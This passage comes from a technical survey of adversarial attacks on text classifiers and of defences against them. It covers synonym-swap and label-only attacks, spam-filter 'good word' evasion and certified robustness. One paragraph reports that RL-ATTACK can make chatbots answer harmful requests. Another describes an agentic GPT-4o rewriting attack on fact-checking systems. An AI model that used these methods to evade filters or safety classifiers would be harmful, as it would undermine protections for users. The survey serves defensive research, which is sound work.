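That network didn't use the 01 loss. When the group tried the same kind of attack on networks that did, the results were better but uneven. *Defending against substitute model black box adversarial attacks with the 01 loss* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020) reports 37.1% accuracy on photographs of faces, compared with 1.9% for a comparable network with an ordinary loss. On street signs the gap was much smaller, 34.6% to 24%.

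The white-box tests are more informative. *Accuracy of White Box and Black Box Adversarial Attacks* covers all 45 ways of pairing the ten CIFAR10 categories, with a vote of eight networks for each pair. Before the attack, average accuracy was in the 80s for every type of network. Xue's doctoral research reports the results pair by pair and extends them to STL10 and to convolutional networks. PGD took 20 steps and could change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255. These are the average accuracies after the attack:

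| Activation and training | CIFAR10, one hidden layer | STL10, one hidden layer | CIFAR10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, gradient descent | 0.2% | 7.7% | 3.7% |
| Sign, approximate gradients | 0.1% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| ReLU, coordinate descent | 0.2% | 1.6% | not tested |
| Sign, 01 loss, coordinate descent | 31.4% | 8.5% | 9.0% |

The 01-loss vote is far ahead in the first column, with results ranging from 8% for birds and deer to 73% for frogs and ships. Its average of 31% is still well below the 50% baseline for two-way tasks.

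Most of the lead disappears in the other two columns. On STL10, the 01-loss vote was less than one percentage point ahead of the ordinary ReLU vote, and its accuracy fell below 1% on 14 of the 45 pairs. Xue suggests that 20 hidden units are too few for STL10 images, which contain nine times as many numbers as CIFAR10 images. The text networks take in only 200 numbers, so they may not have this problem. The convolutional result is harder to dismiss, because those networks started at about 95% and still fell to 9%.

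### Whether 01-loss training is a different case

The NJIT group responds to the binarized results by arguing that its networks also have sign activations, but that its different training method leads to different solutions. In one of its 2020 experiments, a substitute-model attack reduced the accuracy of both an ordinary and a binarized network to almost 0%, while a 01-loss network kept 40%. The first column of the table above also supports this argument, since the sign networks trained with approximate gradients did no better than ReLU networks.

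The 2023 paper goes further and attributes the defence to the 01 loss, because the accuracy of ReLU networks trained by coordinate descent also fell to nearly zero. But that comparison changes both the loss and the activation. The paper doesn't test a sign network trained by coordinate descent with an ordinary loss, so the gain could come from the 01 loss or from combining sign units with a random search.

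Voting also contributes to robustness. The eight bird-and-deer networks each fell to almost zero accuracy when Xue attacked them individually, whereas the vote kept 8%. The smooth approximation was therefore good enough to break each network on this task. The vote held up better because the attacker needed one image that fooled most of the networks at once. This may be a real obstacle, or 20 steps from one starting point may have been too few to find such an image. Increasing the number of starting points to 20 lowered the accuracy of Gupta and Ajanthan's binarized VGG-16 by almost 19 percentage points.

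The 01-loss networks pass one check for gradient masking, because attacking them directly worked better than using images made to fool other networks. Images made to fool ordinary ReLU networks left the 01-loss vote with 59% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 31% under direct attack. The same images cut the accuracy of sign networks trained with approximate gradients to 0.6%. This difference between the two kinds of network is the best evidence for the group's claim that adversarial images transfer poorly to 01-loss networks.

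The claim holds much less well for convolutional networks. Images made to fool an ordinary convolutional network reduced the 01-loss version's accuracy from about 95% to 22%, compared with 11% for the version trained with approximate gradients. An attacker who can train an ordinary network of the same design on similar data could do this without querying the target. Xue also found that the 01 loss did not make convolutional networks clearly robust to images made for other types of network. This matters for the text models because CNN01-FS, the model TextFooler struggled with most on long reviews, is also convolutional.

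The sign networks looked most robust under label-only attacks. Xue used one called HopSkipJump, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. The usual measure is the final distance from the original, and a larger distance suggests a more robust network. For convolutional networks on CIFAR10, the median distance averaged 1.3 with ReLU activations, 5.2 with sign activations and approximate gradients, and 4.8 with the 01 loss. The benefit seems to come from the sign activations, since the 01 loss didn't increase the distance further.

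These distances are misleading about how close the nearest misclassified images are. Each CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, so PGD's limit of 16 out of 255 allows a total distance of at most

(16/255) × √3072 ≈ 3.5.

Within that distance, PGD reduced the two kinds of sign network to 4% and 9% accuracy. HopSkipJump typically stopped further away, so it missed closer images that a white-box attacker could find. Xue wrote that the gap might close with more queries.

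### How a white-box attack on the text models could work

The small text network, SCD01, would be easier to analyse than any of these image networks. Because it averages the word vectors, replacing a word with vector v by one with vector v′ in a text of n words changes the total of hidden unit j by exactly

W_j · (v′ − v) / n.

The changes from several swaps simply add up, so an attacker who knew the weights could plan them without gradients or a straight-through estimator.

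Khalil and colleagues' approach would also work here. The integer program would need a yes-or-no variable for each candidate synonym and each of the 160 hidden units in the eight networks, plus a rule that every position gets exactly one word. The solver would then look for the choice of words that makes the most networks misclassify the text. Khalil and colleagues' solver handled 200 hidden units when the limit on changes was tight, but a long review can have thousands of candidate synonyms and might take far longer, so it would make sense to start with short MR sentences. On IMDB, even a search stopped early could show how many of the reviews that survived TextFooler have a misclassified version within the same synonym lists.

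## Attacks that need only the predicted label

An outside attacker rarely has a text classifier's weights, and many services don't show confidence scores either, but the label is much harder to hide. Spammers exploited this long before neural text classifiers were common, since anyone can open an email account, send messages to it and check which ones land in the junk folder.

### Good words in spam

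*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both kinds give each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if typical of legitimate mail. They add up the weights in a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer can therefore lower the total by adding "good words" with strongly negative weights, without changing the sales pitch.

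The filter's verdicts are enough to find such words. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and turns it into a spam message one word at a time, stopping when the filter first blocks it. This message is only just over the threshold. The attacker then adds each word from a dictionary to it in turn, and any word that gets the message through is a good one. A slower version of the attack also compares good words with spammy ones to find the strongest. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries needed to find them in brackets:

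| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public texts | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| Any good words | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

For the guesses in the first row, Lowd and Meek chose words that were much more common in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. Each figure comes from the collection of English that worked best against that filter, and a real spammer wouldn't know in advance which collection that was. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes, but a spammer using them against maximum entropy would have needed 735 words.

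The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but easier to fool once the attacker could send queries. It relied on a few words with very large weights. When it was retrained with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacker had to add 60% to 100% more words. *Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper by the same two researchers, gives efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, which both filters are.

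Good-word attacks add text, so a substitution set of synonyms doesn't cover them. But label-only attacks that swap synonyms also depend on getting close to the classifier's boundary, where changing one word can change the label.

### Working back from a misclassified text

A single synonym seldom changes the label of a whole review, so an attacker who tries swaps one at a time usually learns nothing. Saxena's TextDecepter (August 2020) therefore also tries each swap on smaller pieces of the text. If replacing "good" with "decent" flips the label of one sentence on its own, the attack treats this as a sign that the swap helps and keeps it. This lowered the accuracy of all three targeted classifiers by more than 50 percentage points, while changing only about 3% of the words in IMDB reviews. However, the method assumes that the sentences' contributions to the label add up, and the number of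 queries needed to rank the sentences can grow exponentially with the number of sentences.

Four months later, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, took a different approach that most later attacks have copied. Their attack first finds any misclassified version of the text, however clumsy, and then improves it:

1. Pick 30% of the word positions at random. Replace the words there one by one with random synonyms, chosen from up to 50 neighbours with the same part of speech, and stop as soon as the label flips.
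2. Try putting each original word back. Rank the restorations that leave the text misclassified by how much closer they bring it to the original, and make them in that order until one would restore the correct label.
3. Run a genetic search, which keeps a population of up to 30 misclassified versions. Each round mixes words from two of them and tries better synonyms at the changed positions. Versions closer to the original are more likely to survive. The search runs for up to 100 rounds.

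The attacker can calculate how similar each new version is to the original without querying the classifier. The attacker needs the classifier only to check whether the new version is still misclassified, and the predicted label is enough for that.

Maheshwary and colleagues ran the attack on the same 1,000 texts per collection as the 2019 TextFooler study. These are the after-attack accuracies, with the share of words changed in attacks on BERT:

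| Collection | WordCNN, TextFooler → label-only | BERT, TextFooler → label-only | Words changed, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2.8 → 2.5% | 11.5 → 7.4% | 16.7 → 10.7% |
| IMDB | 0.0 → 0.0% | 13.6 → 1.1% | 6.1 → 3.1% |
| Yelp | 1.1 → 1.1% | 6.6 → 5.2% | 13.9 → 6.4% |
| AG's News | 1.5 → 1.0% | 12.5 → 5.8% | 22.0 → 12.2% |

This attack did better than TextFooler despite having less information, partly because it searches much more extensively, while TextFooler settles each word once and never returns to it. It also had looser limits, since TextFooler rejects candidates below fixed similarity thresholds. This attack tries to make the text as similar as possible to the original but sets no minimum similarity, and discards only results with more than 25% of the words changed. People who labelled a sample of the altered IMDB reviews gave 96% of them the original label, so most of the successes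 on long reviews were probably real classifier errors.

The paper doesn't report how many queries the attack used, but its settings allow up to 1,275 for a single word. Improving one position can take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for its synonyms, and the search may return to the same position 25 times.

### What a fixed budget changes

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks that were each limited to 2,000 queries per text. Its own attack also starts from a random misclassified version of the text. If restoring or replacing a word makes the classifier right again, the attack records that position as important and becomes less likely to change it. The table below gives the attack success rates. Genetic and PSO also evolve a population of texts, but they use confidence scores.

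| Attack | BERT: IMDB | BERT: MR | BERT: AG | WordCNN: IMDB | WordCNN: MR | WordCNN: AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic (scores) | 50.9% | 65.6% | 40.5% | 59.6% | 72.9% | 70.0% |
| PSO (scores) | 60.3% | 74.4% | 45.8% | 55.6% | 80.7% | 83.5% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues (labels) | 77.0% | 65.8% | 54.7% | 74.0% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| TextHacker (labels) | 81.5% | 73.1% | 63.2% | 77.8% | 78.3% | 81.7% |

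On long IMDB reviews, both label-only attacks beat both score-based ones. The score-based attacks need many queries to become effective, and their success rates rose quickly when Yu and colleagues allowed more, but stayed below TextHacker's. The comparison doesn't include TextFooler, which needs far fewer queries. Still, it shows that withholding confidence scores is weak protection, at least for these classifiers.

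The success rates are lower than in the 2020 paper partly because Yu and colleagues allowed only four synonyms per word. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) went back to 50 synonyms and set a limit of 1,000 queries. BERT's accuracy under attack fell to 0.1% on IMDB, 1.0% on MR and 2.8% on AG's News. All four attacks in the study produced these same figures because they share a random first step, which alone determines whether the label flips.

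The attacks differ in how well they repair the text afterwards. Against WordCNN, the random swaps changed 31% of the words in an average IMDB review, and HQA-Attack reduced this to 3.3%. On MR, it reduced the share from 39% to 11%. HQA-Attack restores original words one at a time and recalculates the similarities after each one. It then estimates which direction in word-vector space would bring a replacement closer to the original meaning, so it doesn't have to query every synonym. Against BERT with the same budget, it left 3.6% of the words in IMDB reviews changed, compared with 5.6% for the 2020 attack.

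A tighter budget therefore mainly produces worse English, which matters much less to a spammer than to someone who needs a convincing text. Ten volunteers gave 87% of HQA-Attack's altered MR sentences the correct label, compared with 83% to 85% for the other three attacks.

LBA, the attack that Guo and colleagues propose, also begins with random swaps but can return repeatedly to positions it has already changed. It sometimes accepts a version that looks slightly worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck, and it estimates how promising a candidate is before using a query on it. *PivotAttack* (2026) instead starts from the original text and looks for the few words that keep its label from changing. It reports higher success rates with fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks.

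Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, observed that seven label-only attacks succeed on different texts, so they searched for an ordered chain of three. They used 100 MR sentences and a BERT classifier for the search, then applied the same chain to other datasets and models. Each attack in the chain starts again from the original text with whatever queries remain. The chain consistently did better than the strongest single attacks. A weak attack can be useful in the chain if it succeeds on texts that the strong ones miss. A classifier that survives one label-only attack may therefore still fail against another.

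### How random swaps get past a vote

Xue and Roshan's text networks gave TextFooler a score with only nine levels. An attack that uses only the predicted label can't be misled by such scores.

Three networks vote on a film review, and each votes "positive" if its total is above zero. The totals start at 7, 8 and 9. Five of the review's words have one allowed synonym each. Deleting any one word moves each total by at most 5, and swapping one word for its synonym lowers each total by at most 3, so no single deletion or swap changes a vote. TextFooler therefore stalls, as in the earlier example of eight networks, and stops with the review unchanged.

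A label-only attack keeps its random swaps whether or not they seem to help:

| Change | Network A | Network B | Network C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 9 | positive |
| story → tale | 8 | 8 | 7 | positive |
| gripping → riveting | 5 | 5 | 6 | positive |
| ending → finale | 5 | 5 | 5 | positive |
| superb → splendid | 2 | 2 | 5 | positive |
| tender → gentle | −1 | −1 | 4 | negative |
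| "story" restored | −2 | −1 | 6 | negative |
| "ending" restored | −2 | −1 | 7 | negative |

The fifth swap flips two votes and the label. The attack then restores "story" and "ending", and the label stays flipped. Restoring any of the other three words would make the first two totals positive again, so the attack stops with three swaps. TextFooler couldn't reach this misclassified text, even though it was in the substitution set.

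This example shows which test is missing for the sign networks, but it doesn't predict the result. The effects of real swaps could easily cancel out. In the averaging network SCD01, the effects of swaps on each hidden total add up exactly. If each of 60 random swaps in a long review is equally likely to push a total up or down, their combined effect is typically only about √60, or eight, times that of one swap, which might not be enough to change the label. On images, the label-only attack HopSkipJump also missed errors close to the original image in sign networks.

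An attacker who knew that SCD01 averages word vectors could adapt Saxena's method. Swapping a word moves the average much further in a short text, so testing swaps on single sentences might reveal which ones help. The query budget should also be well above 1,000, since TextFooler averaged more than 3,000 queries per IMDB review against SCD01.

### Attackers that learn or rewrite

Two attacks from 2026 need far fewer queries per text, but neither is limited to synonym swaps. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small attacking network by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries replacements and is rewarded according to how much they lower the target's confidence in the correct label. The attack therefore needs the target's confidence scores. It ranks the tokens of a text by deleting each in turn, picks the three most important and tries up to 40 learned replacements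 for each.

The classifiers it targeted were versions of BERT that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives their after-attack accuracy on three test sets, with queries per text in brackets:

| Test set | RL-ATTACK | Same attacker, untrained | TextFooler | HQA-Attack (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0% (13) | 5.7% (18) | 4.0% (60) | 1.3% (1,000) |
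| MNLI, matched | 0.9% (15) | 3.0% (14) | 9.6% (78) | 2.9% (1,000) |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.8% (16) | 2.1% (32) | 8.3% (86) | 1.7% (1,000) |

The bracketed figures exclude the queries made during training, which the researchers ran offline on classifiers they could query easily. Training helped, but the attacker was already very effective without it, probably because it can insert any token from its vocabulary. In one example, it replaced a full stop with the letter g, which turned "people." into "peopleg". A reader would recognise this as a typing error that leaves the correct label unchanged, but no synonym list would contain it. The method also doesn't require the altered text to be grammatical.

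The same technique can make chatbots answer harmful requests, but its success varies widely between models. One safety classifier rated only 11.5% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses as safe after the attack, compared with 92.6% for the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that rewrites whole sentences. Its targets are four fact-checking systems that look up evidence for a claim and then call it true or false. One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and a second revises the instructions after each failure. The attacker sees only the verdict and gets ten queries per claim.

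On a sample of 500 political claims, the attack succeeded 20%, 30% and 40% of the time against three modern systems. Against ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords, it succeeded 97% of the time, but the researchers counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer. Attacking each claim cost between 30 and 50 cents.

TextFooler and three other established attacks succeeded at most 3.9% of the time against the modern systems, but they need scores, so they had to use a substitute classifier, while the rewriting attack could query the real target. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unequal and point out that rewriting still succeeded 15% to 36% of the time without any revision of the instructions. But that version could query the target too, so its results don't show how much of the advantage came from rewriting and how much from access. A label-only synonym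 attack with the same ten queries would have been a better comparison.

Some of the rewrites may also have changed the correct answer. The rewrites used more hedging words than the originals, such as "reportedly" and "potentially", and were 28% to 54% longer. "The senator reportedly took a bribe" can be true even if the senator took nothing. Automatic checks, including one by GPT-4o, approved every successful rewrite, but no person judged them. Bethany and colleagues had calibrated the similarity thresholds with human ratings of 200 other pairs.

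If these rewrites did preserve the meaning, they are close to the kind that the fourth standard for "fool-proof" covers, since they change structure and wording together. Simplifying each text before checking it cut the success rate against the modern systems to between 10% and 21%. The paper doesn't report an attack designed to get through the simplification.

### Limits on queries

Yu and colleagues note that a service could block anyone who submits too many texts in a short time, and Guo and colleagues add that many similar texts can reveal an attacker. A 1,000-query search submits hundreds of near-copies of one review, which should be fairly easy to spot. Price is a weaker obstacle, since even a 2,000-query attack costs less than five dollars at the commercial rate given earlier.

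Whether an attack is worth that many queries depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable to get 10 million messages past a filter, but that 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A synonym attack must start over for each new text, so a limit on queries would hinder someone disguising a thousand different posts more than a spammer who needs one message that works.

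A limit on queries also has to be very low to stop the first step of a label-only attack, the random word swaps. Replacing 30% of the words in a 215-word review takes at most about 65 queries, one after each swap. A cap of 100 would allow these swaps but cut short the repairs that follow, so some attackers would get texts that are misclassified but badly written. Ten queries were enough for many of the rewritten claims, and a cap that low would probably inconvenience honest users too.

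Other attackers can get around the query limit. The good-word lists in the first row of the spam table needed no queries. An attacker with a similar classifier can practise on it, or train an attack such as RL-ATTACK on it, and query the real classifier only at the end. Someone with many accounts can split the queries among them. In each case, the limit makes misclassified texts slower or harder to find but does not reduce their number in the substitution set.

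Lowd and Meek also considered having the filter give inconsistent answers to confuse the attacker. If the errors are random, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If the filter is inconsistent only near its threshold, the attacker can infer from the inconsistency that the threshold is close. Both versions make the filter less accurate for everyone else.

Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. Adding up to 100 good words per message got almost all spam past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on these altered messages, the filter blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the experiment didn't include a spammer who searched for new words after the retraining, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that filters would learn faster than spammers.

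## Proofs that cover every substitution on a list

A spammer who fails to get past a retrained filter can always search again, and failed searches, however many, don't prove that a substitution set contains no misclassified text. A certificate is a proof that it contains none. There are far too many variants to check one at a time, so a certification method must check huge numbers of them at once.

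### One code for each group of words

The simplest way is to make the variants identical before the classifier receives them. Suppose a program replaces "superb", "splendid" and "magnificent" with a single code, both in training and in use. Swapping one of these words for another then leaves the classifier's input exactly as it was. Write α for the encoder and g for the classifier behind it. If α gives every text in S(x) the same code, then

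f(x') = g(α(x')) = g(α(x)) = f(x) for all x' in S(x).

Every text that the system labels correctly therefore has a certificate. After-attack accuracy equals clean accuracy for any attack that uses only substitutions on the list. This meets the third standard by design, whatever kind of classifier g is.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *Robust Encodings* as a defence against typing errors, and say that it extends easily to synonyms. Their attacker may make one small spelling change to each word but must leave the first and last letters in place. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants under this rule.

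Misspellings overlap, which complicates the grouping. "Aut" could be a mistyped "at" or a mistyped "aunt", so an encoder whose output never changes under typos has to give both words the same code. One version of the encoder merges all words linked this way. Another merges words only where the extra stability is worth losing the distinction between them. Typos can then give some texts several possible codes, but usually few enough for a computer to try them all. In SST-2, 66% of the film-review sentences had only one possible code.

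Jones and colleagues put both encoders in front of BERT. These are average accuracies over six language tasks:

| System | No typos | Under a search attack | Worst case over all allowed typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| BERT, all linked words merged | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT, selective merging | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

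The figures in the last column are guaranteed, and they are far above what the typo corrector achieved against one limited attack. With the better encoder, clean accuracy drops by about 10 percentage points.

### Why synonyms chain together

Synonyms are harder to group than typos because synonymy isn't transitive. "Good" is close to "decent", "decent" to "passable", and "passable" to "poor". If each of these swaps must leave the code unchanged, all four words must share a code, and the classifier can no longer distinguish "a good film" from "a poor film".

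Jia and colleagues checked how far such chains extend in their own synonym lists. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 were in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Most of the remaining words had no neighbours. The encoder would therefore erase many of the distinctions that matter most for judging a review.

In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) break up the chains instead. Their program goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. When it reaches a word without a code, it assigns the code of the nearest synonym that has one. If none has one, the word itself becomes a new code. The program then gives the same code to any of the word's synonyms that still lack one.

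The cuts leave some listed substitutions unprotected. Suppose the program reaches "good" first and gives its code to "decent", then reaches "poor" and gives a different code to "passable". "Decent" and "passable" are listed synonyms, but swapping them now changes the classifier's input. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the processing order can split a set of synonyms.

The defence still worked well against the attacks tested. On IMDB, a convolutional network with the encoder had 86.8% clean accuracy and 66% to 72% accuracy under three synonym attacks, compared with 4% to 13% under attack without the encoder. BERT with the encoder fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. However, these results cover only specific attacks, and the paper doesn't calculate the worst case. Trying every reachable code would give the worst case for a short text, but a review with 20 words that can each switch between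 two codes already has about a million combinations.

### Pushing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation keeps the words distinct and calculates limits on the network's output for any of them. For each position in the text, it finds the lowest and highest value of every coordinate across the vectors of all the allowed words. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.

The method then works out the range of every unit in the next layer. To find a unit's highest possible total, it uses the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights. The lowest total uses the opposite ends. If the activation function never falls as its input rises, applying it to both ends gives the range of the unit's output. The method repeats this for each layer up to the final scores. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than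 every other label's highest possible score, no allowed text can change the label.

The box may also contain points that correspond to no word. Suppose two synonyms have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), which give a square box. For a unit that calculates 2x₁ + x₂, the box gives a range of 0 to 3, which is exact because the two words give 0 and 3. For a unit that calculates x₁ − x₂, both words give 0, but the box gives −1 to 1 because it includes the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). This extra width can grow from layer to layer. It can prevent the method from certifying a text on which the classifier is robust, but it never makes a certificate wrong.

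Jia and colleagues reduced the slack through training. They added a layer that transforms each word vector before the box is drawn, so that the network could arrange synonyms to fit boxes better. Without this arrangement, none of their convolutional networks got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data. They also trained the network to minimise

(1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (upper limit on the loss over the box),

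where κ sets the weight given to the worst case. The boxes started small and grew during training, because using full-sized boxes from the start cost 5 percentage points of certified accuracy.

The results on 1,000 IMDB reviews were:

| Model and training | Accuracy under the Genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional, with random synonym swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% |
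| Convolutional, worst-case training | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Averaged word vectors, worst-case training | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| LSTM, worst-case training | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true share of reviews on which a classifier is robust lies between the two columns. The columns differ by less than one percentage point for the convolutional network with worst-case training. For the one trained on random swaps, the share could be anywhere from almost zero to 35%.

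Worst-case training lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it wider or deeper didn't help, so the method seems to restrict what the network can learn. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long, but certifying 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, compared with over three hours to run the Genetic attack on them.

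Certificates this fast could be useful in a live service, even though the service receives only the altered text. If the synonym lists are symmetric, so that "movie" may become "film" whenever "film" may become "movie", the original belongs to the substitution set of the altered text. A proof that the label is constant over that set therefore shows that the swaps didn't change the label. The service can send texts without such a proof to a person. The proof doesn't show that the label is correct, because the classifier may have mislabeled the original.

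A cap on the number of swaps needs a different shape from the box. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who may change at most δ words or characters. A box around all the resulting texts would include the text in which every word has changed at once, which the cap forbids. So they take the vector representation x₀ of the original text and each text p_m that differs from it by one swap, and stretch each difference by a factor of δ:

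z_m = x₀ + δ(p_m − x₀).

Any text with δ swaps is the average of the corresponding δ stretched points, so it lies inside the shape whose corners are x₀ and all the z_m. The number of corners grows only with the number of single swaps. Huang and colleagues put each corner through the first layer and use ordinary intervals for the later layers.

Both versions have trouble with large models. Jones and colleagues noted in 2020 that the bounds become looser as networks get deeper, and that BERT breaks words into pieces, so changing a word may also change the number of inputs. These problems are a strong reason to use an encoder, which needs no bounds on the network behind it.

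### Bounds on how fast the output can change

Another approach limits the slope of the network. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M. Its entry M_ij is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input number j, anywhere in the allowed region. If an attack changes input j by δ_j, then output i changes by at most

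M_i1|δ_1| + M_i2|δ_2| + ...

For example, suppose a classifier labels a text "positive" whenever its score is above zero, and a text scores 2.0. If the relevant entries of M are 0.5 and 0.2, and a swap changes the two inputs by 1 and 2, the score can fall by at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. It stays at 1.1 or above, so the label can't change.

Bouri and Saoud calculated such matrices for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer design that also reads text in order. They added the sum of the entries to the training loss to make the networks less sensitive. With this method, an LSTM that reads reviews in both directions took 25 seconds per pass over the data, compared with almost five minutes with interval bounds.

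*S-GBT*, by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), adds limits on curvature, meaning how fast the slopes themselves can change. With T_ijk as the limit on the second derivative of output i with respect to inputs j and k, the new bound on the change is

Σ_j M_ij|δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk|δ_j||δ_k|.

This can't give a tighter certificate than the 2025 bound for the same network. M already limits the slopes everywhere in the region, so the first sum is enough and the second only makes the total larger. A curvature term would help if the first sum used the actual slopes at the original text, which may be much smaller than M. Penalising curvature in training may still make a network harder to attack.

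The 2025 paper reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, and the 2026 paper reports 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics. Both figures match the papers' results under the PSO attack, and neither paper reports the share of texts for which its inequality proves the label. For LSTMs, the matrix covers only the last step in each direction, so a proof for a whole text would also have to track how earlier words affect the state that reaches that step. The figures are therefore evidence that the classifiers withstand particular attacks, which is the first standard, not the third.

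The 2026 results also use a different base. Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so a network with 63.3% clean accuracy could score 90.7% after the attack. The 2025 paper says it attacked randomly chosen texts. Multiplying the 2026 figures by clean accuracy puts them on roughly the same footing:

| Model and collection | 2025: clean → after PSO | 2026: clean | 2026: after PSO, as reported | 2026: after PSO, share of all texts |
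|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 90.2 → 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73% |
| Two-way LSTM, IMDB | 89.6 → 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo | 72.8 → 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| Two-way LSTM, Yahoo | 73.0 → 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 60% |

On this reading, the newer method did worse in all four cases, although the paper reports improvements of 8 to 23 percentage points. The 2025 results against attacks are strong. BERT with the growth-bound method kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 10.3% for plain BERT. S4 did much worse, with 43% to 53% accuracy under the three attacks for which the paper gives figures.

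### A certificate for the averaged sign network

Nobody appears to have published a certificate for Xue and Roshan's text networks, but the averaged network, SCD01, is unusually easy to certify. The calculation below is not from any of these papers, and its example numbers are invented.

Hidden unit j outputs the sign of

b_j + (1/n) × (sum over the n positions of W_j · v),

where v is the vector of the word at each position. The attacker chooses each word separately. To find the lowest possible total L_j, take the allowed word with the smallest W_j · v at every position. Taking the largest at every position gives the highest total, U_j. Both are exact, because in each case there is a real text in the substitution set that produces them.

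If L_j is above zero, the unit outputs +1 for every allowed text. If U_j is below zero, it always outputs −1. Otherwise the bounds don't determine the output, and the worst-case calculation uses whichever sign counts against the correct label.

In this example, three words in a review have one synonym each: "gripping" (riveting), "ending" (finale) and "superb" (splendid). The table shows each word's contribution to three hidden units, already divided by n, with the synonym's contribution after the slash. The other words' contributions and the thresholds add up to zero.

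| Unit (final weight) | gripping / riveting | ending / finale | superb / splendid | Lowest to highest total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3) | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.1 / −0.1 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.2 | always +1 |
| B (−1) | −0.2 / −0.4 | −0.3 / −0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 | −0.6 to −0.1 | always −1 |
| C (2) | 0.3 / 0.1 | −0.2 / −0.4 | 0.2 / 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.3 | free |

Unit A contributes 3 × 1 = 3 to the final total, and unit B contributes −1 × −1 = 1. Unit C contributes either 2 or −2. The worst-case total is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, which is above the final threshold of zero. All eight versions of the review therefore get the label "positive", and the proof didn't require classifying any of them.

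For a 215-word review with eight synonyms per word, certifying all eight networks this way takes about 62 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The program should ignore margins as small as its rounding errors.

The method never wrongly certifies a label as secure, but it can fail to certify one that is. Suppose the fixed units contribute 2 and there are two free units, each with weight 1.5. The calculation gives a worst case of 2 − 3 = −1 and proves nothing. But one unit may turn negative only if "riveting" replaces "gripping", and the other only if "gripping" stays. Both can't happen in the same text, so the real worst case is 2 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2. Checking the two choices for this word separately would prove the label secure. A program could split on more words, although each split can double the computation.

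The result of a vote is guaranteed once enough networks have certificates for the same label. If five of the eight networks have certificates for "positive", the other three can't change the result. But a vote can be robust even when no network has a certificate. If three networks vote and each misclassifies a different variant of the text, at least two still classify every variant correctly.

Longer reviews protect the averaging network against single swaps, but not against an attacker who may replace every word. The gap between L_j and U_j is the average of the gaps at each position, so it doesn't shrink as reviews get longer. Capping the number of swaps would help a lot, because with at most ten swaps, the lowest total would include only the ten largest reductions.

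TextFooler reduced SCD01's accuracy to 51% on IMDB and 14% on MR, so certified accuracy on the same texts can't exceed those figures if the lists include every substitution TextFooler may make. Certified accuracy could be higher with the shorter lists of Jia and colleagues. Their network with averaged vectors and ordinary activations reached 68.9% on IMDB, which is the obvious figure for a sign network to beat.

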